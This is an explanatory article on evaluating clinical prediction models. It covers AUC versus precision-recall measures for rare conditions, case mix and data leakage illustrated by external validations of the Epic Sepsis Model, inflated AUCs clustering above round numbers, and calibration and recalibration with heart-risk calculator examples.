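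### Does AUC flatter models when cases are rare?

The same model can have an AUC of 0.855 and a PPV of only 5.6%. Some researchers therefore conclude that AUC is the wrong measure for rare conditions and prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") at every threshold. The area under this curve is roughly the average PPV when the threshold is set at each case's score in turn. Random guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence. For the model in the 10,000-person example, the area is about 0.90 at a prevalence of 50% and about 0.20 at 1%.

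Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made an early case for switching from ROC to precision-recall plots. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same for both datasets. But at one point on the curve, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives in the first dataset and 1,600 in the second, so the PPV dropped from about 75% to about 25%.

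They also tested five programs that search genomes for the genes of small molecules called microRNAs. In one dataset, 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. The program with the highest AUC (0.886) had a precision-recall area of 0.054, while another had a lower AUC (0.772) but a higher precision-recall area (0.106).

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied directly. Their simulations showed the same thing: at one point on an unchanged ROC curve, the PPV was 0.87 with nine negatives for each positive and 0.39 with 99. They drew the opposite conclusion. The ROC curve hides nothing, they argue, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the PPV from a point on the curve:

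PPV = sensitivity / (sensitivity + false-positive rate × healthy people per sick person)

In the 10,000-person example, precision is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1 × 99), or 6.6%. They argue that AUC stays the same because the model separates the two groups equally well in both datasets, while the precision-recall area falls because it depends on both the model's performance and the prevalence. They also tried to correct the precision-recall area for prevalence, for example by subtracting or dividing by the score for random guessing, but none of the corrections worked because the effect of prevalence differs between classifiers.

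This reply is mathematically correct, but it is less useful to someone reading a paper that reports an AUC without the curve, because a PPV cannot be calculated from the AUC alone.

### Which mistakes count most

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve can both be calculated by averaging false-positive rates, with the threshold set at each sick person's score in turn. AUC is 1 minus the average rate. For the precision-recall area, each rate is first divided by the share of people flagged at that threshold. The average of the results is then multiplied by the share of people who are healthy and subtracted from 1. Few people are flagged at high thresholds, so the division gives more weight to mistakes there.

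The seven patients whose ROC curve was drawn by hand show how the AUC differs from the precision-recall area. From highest score to lowest, they are sick, healthy, sick, healthy, sick, healthy, healthy. The AUC is 0.75 and the precision-recall area is 0.76. Swapping the second and third patients corrects one ranking mistake, and swapping the fourth and fifth corrects another. Either swap alone raises the AUC to 0.83, but the first raises the precision-recall area to 0.87 and the second raises it only to 0.81.

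The choice between AUC and the precision-recall area depends on which mistakes matter, and the rarity of positive cases does not determine that. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the highest-scoring candidates matter. For cancer screening they prefer AUC, because the cases at risk of being missed have low scores. That recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because AUC gives low-scoring mistakes the same weight as high-scoring ones, while the precision-recall area gives them less.

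They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups where the condition is more common, because those groups supply most of the high scores. In a simulation, they repeatedly adjusted how a model ranked members of two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Choosing the adjustments by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing them by precision-recall area mainly helped the higher-prevalence group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the ranking worse in the other. In four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

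Van Calster and colleagues object that the precision-recall curve leaves out true negatives. If four more healthy people joined the seven patients, all with scores of 0.05, the precision-recall area would not change, while the AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.88. Ignoring true negatives makes sense for a search engine, whose users don't care how many irrelevant pages it left out, but in medicine a woman with a benign tumour who avoids extensive surgery counts as a success. The example also supports those who prefer the precision-recall curve, because it shows that a study can raise its AUC by including people who are obviously healthy.

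### The argument since 2025

McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is better than AUC for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. Despite rebuttals of this claim, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that AUC "can be deceptive under severe class imbalance", because many false positives can be a small share of a very large healthy group.

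Some newer work addresses a separate concern, that AUC is unreliable when there are few cases. Minus and colleagues varied the number of records and the share of patients who attempted suicide. The error in the estimated AUC depended on the number of attempts, and it was close to zero once there were about 1,000, even when fewer than one patient in 200 made an attempt. AUC can therefore be estimated accurately for a rare condition if the dataset is large enough. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026), random predictions had an average AUC of about 0.5 at every ratio of positives to negatives, but a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance, probably because the smaller group had very few members at the extreme ratios.

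Kitchen and colleagues offer the best recent evidence for the critics, but they overstate their case by writing that the c statistic (the AUC) "ceases to have meaning" when one outcome is far rarer than the other. They predicted suicide using Maryland hospital records, with about one suicide for every 436 living patients. A model trained on equal numbers of suicides and living patients had an AUC of 0.897 and a precision-recall area of 0.045, compared with 0.913 and 0.246 for a model trained on all the records.

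The PPV rose even more, from 1.4% to 71%, but much of that rise probably came from the threshold. Both models flagged patients with a predicted risk above 50%, and training on equal numbers inflates predicted risks, so the first model flagged far more people. Its sensitivity was 79%, against 14% for the second. The threshold cannot explain the change in the precision-recall area, which depends only on how the patients are ranked. The second model must have put more of the true cases near the top of its list, which is an important improvement for a service that can help only a few hundred people, yet the AUC hardly changed.

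Other recent papers show how easily these separate issues are confused. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* reports models with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 for HER2, a protein that guides treatment. At the default threshold, the models detected only 7% to 8% of positive cases. The paper cites this as a reason to use the precision-recall area, but such low sensitivity mainly shows that the default threshold was too high. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* tested models that predict low blood sugar, which occurred in about 4% of cases. When the researchers balanced the test data, the same models had a markedly higher precision-recall area. The researchers attributed the low precision in the original data to the rarity of low blood sugar, not to poor discrimination,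 yet still concluded that AUC alone can overstate performance.

That conclusion is defensible if "performance" means how many alarms are true. Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, also warn that AUC can mislead when outcomes are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier themselves traced the problem to readers' "intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUC can give the wrong impression when researchers use it to communicate results.

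Despite their titles, neither side thinks a clinic can work out from AUC alone how many of its alarms will be true. PPV changes with prevalence, but AUC does not as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both AUC and the precision-recall area on the grounds that they answer different questions. But the precision-recall area is no easier to interpret than AUC. A doctor can't tell from an area of 0.20 how many alarms will be false. To show that, a paper has to give the PPV at the clinic's threshold, in a population with the clinic's prevalence.

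### Partial AUC

Saito and Rehmsmeier's second criticism does not depend on prevalence. They simulated two classifiers that both had an AUC of 0.8, although one was much better among the highest scores. Their ROC curves crossed, and each classifier's advantage on one side of the crossing cancelled out the other's.

For such cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest using a partial AUC, the area under only part of the ROC curve. They stop at a false-positive rate of 10% because they think nobody would use the model beyond that point. The partial AUC separated the two simulated classifiers and, unlike the precision-recall area, did not change with prevalence. It also showed a larger difference between two real models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Their full AUCs were 0.89 and 0.87, but their partial AUCs differed by 0.07. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020)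 proposed another version in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*.

Partial AUCs are hard to interpret. The model in the 10,000-person example has an area of 0.053 up to a false-positive rate of 10%. Dividing that by the largest possible area, 0.10, gives 0.53, the average sensitivity over that range. Richardson and colleagues use a correction that sets random guessing at 0.5, which would turn the 0.053 into 0.75. None of these numbers is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues calculated a partial AUC of 0.14 by leaving out sensitivities below 80%, and readers who don't know that the maximum was 0.20 could mistake it for a terrible result.

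They object mainly to the cut-off itself. Whether a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" makes sense depends on how many false alarms it causes and how common the disease is. The same is true of a limit on false positives, so no single limit can be right for both clinics in the 10,000-person example. A false-positive rate of 10% means 14 false alarms for each case found at a prevalence of 1%, but one for every seven cases found at 50%.

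Richardson and colleagues describe a laboratory that can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. A limit does make sense here because the budget fixes it, but a false-positive rate of 10% would let through almost 10,000 antibodies that do not bind, about 100 times as many as the laboratory can test. The laboratory would learn more from the share of true binders among the model's top 100, which is the PPV at the threshold it will use.

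## Why the same model gets different AUCs, and why no value counts as good

The same model can have very different AUCs when researchers test it on different groups of people or define the disease differently.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Suppose a blood test gives scores of 9 and 8 to two patients with severe disease, and 6 and 3 to two with mild disease. Two patients with similar symptoms from another cause score 5 and 4, and two healthy volunteers score 2 and 1.

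A study that compares the severe cases with the healthy volunteers gets an AUC of 1, because the sick person scores higher in all four pairs. But healthy volunteers don't come to a clinic for a diagnosis. Among the people who do, the four sick patients and the two with similar symptoms, the test ranks 6 of 8 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. If doctors can recognize the severe cases without the test, it only needs to distinguish the mild cases from the patients with similar symptoms, and its AUC for that is 0.5.

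These differences come from the case mix, the make-up of the tested group, including how ill the cases are and how healthy the others are.

The range of ages in a study matters in the same way. Suppose people with a disease are 70 on average and people without it are 50, and the ages in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. A model that used only age would have an AUC of 0.83 across all adults. Among people aged 60 to 70, its AUC would be only 0.57, because within that range people with the disease are barely older than people without it. Among people who are all 65, everyone would have the same score and the AUC would be 0.5. Adding a few weak predictors would raise the model's AUC a little in each age range, but most of its AUC across all adults would still come from age.

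*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network built to detect hip fractures on X-rays, which had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who had fractures with patients who did not but were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it dropped to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles them, but very little about what a fracture looks like.

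The 0.78 still correctly described how the network ranked that hospital's patients, but there is no reason to expect the same figure at a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody.

Case mix can differ widely even when nobody has chosen an easy comparison. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. The new data came from clinical trials, which often recruit patients who resemble one another. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from case mix. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a model for deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the plausible range for another such group was 0.63 to 0.87.

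### Errors that change the AUC

Case mix can change an AUC without anyone making a mistake. Other differences come from the way researchers test the model.

A model nearly always looks better on the patients used to develop it than on new ones. In the seven patients from the hand-drawn ROC curve, a score unrelated to the disease would reach an AUC of 0.75 or more one time in five. A researcher who tried ten useless markers, unrelated to one another, on those patients would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that reached 0.75. On new patients, that marker would have an average AUC of 0.5. Statisticians call the difference between the two AUCs "optimism". Fitting a complicated model to a small dataset involves the same kind of search, even if the researcher runs the software only once.

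Setting some patients aside for testing solves this problem only if none of their data is used in development. If one scan of a patient is in the development data and another is in the test data, the model may recognize the patient instead of the disease. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) calls this data leakage. Leakage also occurs when a predictor gives away the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after they suspect the disease. Keeping the patients separate does not prevent this, because the test data contains the same clue.

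The diagnoses may also be wrong. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90, but 10% of the people labelled sick are healthy, 10% of those labelled healthy are sick, and the errors are unrelated to the model's scores. If we pair each person labelled sick with each person labelled healthy, both labels are right in 81% of pairs, and the model ranks 90% of these correctly. In 18% of pairs, one label is wrong, so both people have the same true condition and the ranking matches the labels half the time. In the remaining 1%, both labels are wrong, and the ranking matches them only 10% of the time. The measured AUC is therefore 0.729 + 0.09 + 0.001, or 0.82.

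Disagreement on this scale is realistic. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52.

Random errors in the labels lower AUC, but errors that the model also makes can raise it. For example, if a hospital counts patients as having a disease only when a doctor orders a certain test, a model that uses the order as a predictor will get a higher AUC partly because it is detecting the order rather than the disease.

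PROBAST+AI is a checklist for judging studies of prediction models, and 18 of its questions concern how researchers evaluated a model. Reviewers use them to check whether the researchers relied only on the development data, whether they avoided leakage when they split their data, and whether their patients were representative. They also check whether the outcome was determined without using the predictors, and whether the predictors would be available when clinicians are meant to use the model. That last question takes some judgment, because an antibiotic order is available as soon as a doctor enters it but comes too late for a model meant to alert that doctor.

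### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Of these, 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The team found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and only 843 of these involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its PPV 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model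 also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

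Another Michigan team tested how much the AUC depended on timing. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using each stay's highest score up to a chosen moment.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
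| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) that some of the data the model used probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organizations had found that the model helped patients. That may be true, but it doesn't address the criticism of the model's discrimination.

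The drop to 0.47 probably exaggerates the problem, however. The typical patient with sepsis met the criteria after five hours, while the typical patient without it stayed for more than three days. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to reach a high score, so cutting the sepsis cases short lowers the AUC. The model also had less information early in a stay. The table is still strong evidence that an AUC like 0.87 is a poor measure of a model's ability to give early warning.

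### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each health system can train on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Because both versions scored the same patients, case mix cannot explain the improvement. When the team counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

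The model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to find 60% of cases, its PPV was between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, with a PPV of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but a PPV of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. A hospital trying to catch sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

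The AUCs also leave out some patients. The developer advises ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The team acknowledges that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. This could inflate the AUC, although the overall sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals introduced the model.

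*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 198,494 visits and stays, running it silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition of sepsis, 0.89 with the definition used to train the model (Sepsis-3), and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules.

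The mix of patients affected the AUC even more than the definition of sepsis did. With Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure includes 135,163 emergency visits that did not lead to admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. By the study's counts, about two-thirds of all pairs consist of a hospitalized patient who had sepsis and someone who left the emergency department without it, and many of these pairs are easy to rank correctly. The AUC also varied with how urgent the patient's condition seemed on arrival, from 0.74 in the most urgent group to 0.95 in a much less urgent one. Dutta and colleagues explain that very ill patients resemble each other more, which narrows the range of predicted risks.

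These results leave the question of leakage open. When Dutta and colleagues left out scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall, and they conclude that the new version does not share the old one's weakness. But when they left out scores recorded after the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate test is often the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, and in the earlier Michigan data it was the first of the four signs in 47% of the stays with sepsis.

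Even a perfect prediction of Sepsis-3 might come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

### "Acceptable", "excellent" and "outstanding"

Medical papers often translate an AUC into a word. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote three scales from published papers:

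| AUC | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | outstanding | excellent | excellent |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | excellent | good | good |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | acceptable | fair | fair |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | no label | poor | acceptable |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | no label | failed | no label |

An AUC of 0.65 is "poor" on one scale and "acceptable" on another. Papers often credit the first scale to *Applied Logistic Regression*, a textbook by David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow that offers it as a rule of thumb. White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for such thresholds, and attributed their popularity to a preference for round numbers. In *Interpreting area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2022), de Hond and colleagues examined the labels used in 58 papers and recommended reporting AUCs without them.

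The sepsis results show why. On scale A, the second Epic model is "acceptable" for the most urgent patients and "outstanding" for the less urgent group, where its AUC was 0.95. But only 30 of the 25,534 patients in that group had sepsis, so almost any usable threshold would produce mostly false alarms. The labels also don't account for what doctors could do without the model. Comparing the AUC with that of an existing method in the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did with the two versions, is more informative.

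Labels such as "good" can also hide weak evidence. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined the AUCs of models that predict whether facial nerve pain will return after surgery. The average was 0.86, which the paper describes as "good overall discriminative performance". But these AUCs were measured on the data used to train the models, and the paper's test for publication bias found strong signs of a bias towards high values.

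### Too many AUCs just above round numbers

If researchers treat 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as targets, published AUCs should cluster just above them. To test this, White and colleagues searched more than 19 million abstracts in the PubMed database with a text-extraction program. They found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 abstracts. About 31% were confidence interval limits, which they analysed separately. They sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve fitted to the whole distribution.

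There were thousands more AUC values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer than expected just below. Rounding to one decimal place cannot explain this, because the team had removed values such as "0.8" from this analysis. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC in each abstract. It also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty, so editors' preference for impressive results is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

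White and colleagues call the practice behind this "hacking". Researchers can try many sets of predictors, drop patients who are hard to fit, change the definition of the outcome, or keep the best of several random splits of the data. Some of this hacking may be unintentional.

The evidence is convincing for the literature as a whole, but it doesn't show which papers are affected. It also doesn't distinguish researchers who reworked an AUC of 0.79 until it passed 0.8 from those who never submitted the 0.79. Either way, readers see too many AUCs of 0.81, and some of those models will do worse on new patients.

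### Adding a useful marker to a good model

Targets also affect how researchers judge a new predictor. A marker can be clearly associated with a disease and still hardly change the AUC of a model that is already good.

Part of the reason is that a marker whose association with disease sounds strong may still separate sick people from healthy people poorly. Margaret Pepe and colleagues argued this in 2004 using odds ratios. Suppose a yes-or-no marker triples the odds of disease. If 10% of healthy people have the marker, only 25% of sick people have it, and its AUC is 0.575.

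The other part is arithmetic. When independent markers form bell curves with equal spread in the sick and the healthy, the distances between the averages combine like the sides of a right triangle:

d(combined) = √(d₁² + d₂²)

In the simulation by Verbakel and colleagues, each marker was on average 0.8 standard deviations higher in sick people than in healthy people, and adding the second marker raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.79. Adding the same marker to a model with an AUC of 0.90 raises it only to 0.92. The marker is just as informative in both cases, but the distances between the two groups' averages (d) combine like the shorter sides of a right triangle, so a marker with a d of 0.8 increases the model's d only from 1.81 to 1.98.

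Nancy Cook argued in 2007 that researchers who judge markers by AUC may therefore reject useful ones. In the same example, a marker level one standard deviation above the midpoint between the two averages multiplies a person's odds of disease by 2.2, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 20%. A level one standard deviation below the midpoint lowers it to 5%. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 10% or more would treat the first person and not the second, even though the marker raises the AUC by only 0.02.

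Defenders of AUC reply that a small change in AUC reflects a small change in the predictions. The dispute is especially relevant to polygenic risk scores, which combine many small genetic effects. Researchers often add these scores to models that already include age and other risk factors. *Polygenic Risk Prediction of Common Diseases* (Martens, 2021) includes a study whose title states that small improvements in AUC "indicated small changes in predicted risks".

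Both sides can be right, because Cook's argument is about some individuals and the defenders' is about the whole group. Suppose the model with an AUC of 0.90 is used where 1% of people have the disease. About 81% of people will have a predicted risk below 1%, and doubling such a small risk will seldom change what a doctor does. Only about 3% will have a risk between 5% and 20%, where the marker could easily move them across a treatment threshold of 10%. The small rise in AUC correctly shows that the overall ranking has barely improved, but not whether the marker is worth measuring in that 3%. That depends on how many of them it moves in the right direction, and on the harm done by treating people without the disease or missing people who have it.

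## Calibration: whether a predicted risk of 20% means 20%

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 women a 20% risk of a malignant tumour, about 20 of them will have one. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. For example, dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but the model would then predict fewer than four malignant tumours among the 894 women in transIOTA, when there were 434.

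Calibration failures in real models are smaller and harder to notice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. If its predictions are much too high, couples go through a stressful treatment with false hope, however well the model ranks them. Systematic reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

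### Four levels of calibration

The 2019 paper describes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the share of patients who have the condition. To check this, researchers divide the number of cases by the sum of the predicted risks, which gives the observed-to-expected ratio. In transIOTA, ADNEX's predicted risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, so the ratio was 1.23. The average predicted risk was about 40%, but 49% of the women had a malignant tumour.

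The calibration intercept expresses the same error as the amount to add to every patient's log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) so that the expected number of cases equals the observed number. The ideal value is 0, and a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low. ADNEX's intercept was 0.81, and adding 0.81 to the log odds multiplies the odds by 2.25. For a woman with a predicted risk of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, which is a risk of 20%. The same correction would raise the predicted risk of the 55-year-old patient in the 2014 ADNEX paper from 67.6% to 82%.

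A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 women and a 30% risk for each of another 100, and 20 women in each group have a malignant tumour. The predictions add up to 40 tumours, which matches the actual total, but the predicted risk is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Weak calibration therefore also requires the right amount of spread. The calibration slope measures spread by fitting this equation to the patients' outcomes:

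log odds of the condition = a + b × predicted log odds

The slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. ADNEX's slope was 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05). If this were the only error, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to an actual risk of 89%, and a predicted 10% to an actual 11%, differences patients would hardly notice. ADNEX's main problem in this group was that its predicted risks were too low overall.

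Slopes well below 1 are common when researchers fit a complicated model to too little data. The 2019 paper describes a model for blocked coronary arteries that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Considering the slope alone, a predicted risk of 90% meant an actual risk of about 80%, and a predicted 10% meant about 20%. The model's intercept was −1.04, so it also overestimated risk in general. This is surprising because the disease was more common among the Innsbruck patients (44%) than among the patients used to develop the model (31%), which would be expected to make the model underestimate risk. Hospitals have to measure a model's calibration because prevalence alone is a poor guide to how it will fail.

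Most people would assume that a predicted risk of 20% means that 20% of patients given that prediction have the condition. A model is moderately calibrated if this holds for every predicted risk. Researchers check this with a calibration plot, which has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so its predicted risks were too low across nearly the whole range. The average distance between the curve and the predicted risk was 9 percentage points.

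A single number such as this average doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or at which levels of risk. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend the calibration plot as the main check. Drawing one reliably takes many patients, and the 2019 paper mentions a suggested minimum of 200 with the condition and 200 without it. They also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method whose P value doesn't show the kind or size of the error.

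Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. Suppose 200 women have a predicted risk of 20%, and 40 of them have a malignant tumour. This meets the standard for moderate calibration. But if 10 of those tumours are in the 100 women who have not reached menopause and 30 are in the 100 who have, the prediction is too high for the first group and too low for the second. No real model is strongly calibrated, because there are too many combinations of inputs to get them all right. Researchers can still draw separate calibration plots for important groups, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX by menopausal status.

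### What recalibration can repair

The equation that measures the slope can also correct the predicted risks. Researchers estimate a and b from local patients, then apply the equation to each new patient's predicted log odds. Machine-learning papers call this method Platt scaling.

As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC cannot change. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its AUC stayed the same, but the observed-to-expected ratio went from 1.23 to 1.00 and the average distance between the calibration curve and the predicted risks fell from 9 percentage points to 1.

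The values after recalibration look better than they should because the method sets the ratio and the slope to exactly 1 in the patients used to estimate a and b. They would need checking in other women. For a similar reason, an observed-to-expected ratio close to 1 is weak evidence of good calibration if it comes from the data used to develop the model.

ADNEX's accuracy at the 10% threshold fell after recalibration because the model raised many more false alarms. Recalibration was still an improvement, because it brought the predicted risks closer to the real ones. Among women like those in transIOTA, an uncorrected risk of 10% corresponded to a real risk of about 20%, so doctors who meant to operate extensively at 10% were in effect waiting until about 20%. If they find that the corrected model flags too many women, they can choose a higher threshold, knowing what risk it stands for.

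ADNEX's Brier score did improve, falling from 0.133 to 0.118. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

Researchers can raise AUC only by changing how the model ranks patients, for example by adding a predictor or re-estimating the weights of the existing ones. Re-estimating the weights, called refitting, takes more data than estimating a and b. Researchers refitted the coronary model in Innsbruck, which brought its calibration curve closer to the diagonal.

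### Two calculators for heart disease

General practitioners in the United Kingdom use risk calculators to decide which patients need treatment to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Under the traditional rule, a patient counted as high-risk if the predicted chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years was 20% or more.

The 2019 paper compares two of these calculators to argue that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than a poorly calibrated one with a higher AUC. QRISK2, developed from British patient records, was well calibrated. NICE Framingham, an American equation adapted by the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, overestimated risk. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206.

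The figures come from *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012), which tested both calculators on the records of two million patients. The comparison mixes men and women, because 0.776 is NICE Framingham's AUC for women. Its AUC for men was 0.750, so QRISK2 had both the higher AUC and the better calibration. The example therefore does not show a better-calibrated model with a lower AUC.

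It is still a good example of what poor calibration does, because Collins and Altman also report results for QRISK2 at a lower threshold:

| Calculator and threshold | Men selected per 1,000 | Selected men who developed the disease during follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, 20% | 110 | 18 |
| QRISK2, 15% | 191 | 27 |
| NICE Framingham, 20% | 206 | 27 |

(Half of the patients were followed for less than six years, so the last column is lower than a ten-year count would be.)

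NICE Framingham overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at every age, so a predicted risk of 20% meant roughly 15%. With a threshold of 15%, QRISK2 selected almost as many men as NICE Framingham did at 20%, and both found 27 cases. About 81 of the 96 extra men whom NICE Framingham selected at 20% can therefore be attributed to calibration. The other 15 reflect its poorer discrimination, since QRISK2 found as many cases without them.

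A doctor who knew about the error could have used NICE Framingham with a threshold of 25% and selected far fewer men. But each patient would still have been told a risk five points too high. NICE stopped recommending the Framingham equation in 2010. Its 2023 guideline recommends QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, according to *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*.

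### A perfect AUC and 14 false alarms

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) describes five kinds of model trained to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India. On the 61 patients held back for testing, all five had an AUC of 1.00. Four made at most one mistake. The fifth, a logistic regression, found everyone with the disease but wrongly flagged 14 of the 23 people without it, a specificity of 0.39.

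The logistic regression's predicted risks were so far off that the usual threshold did not separate the two groups perfectly, although another threshold would have. Its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by 35 percentage points on average. Eniolade then recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which replaces the predicted risks with a rising series of steps, and the average difference fell to 2 points.

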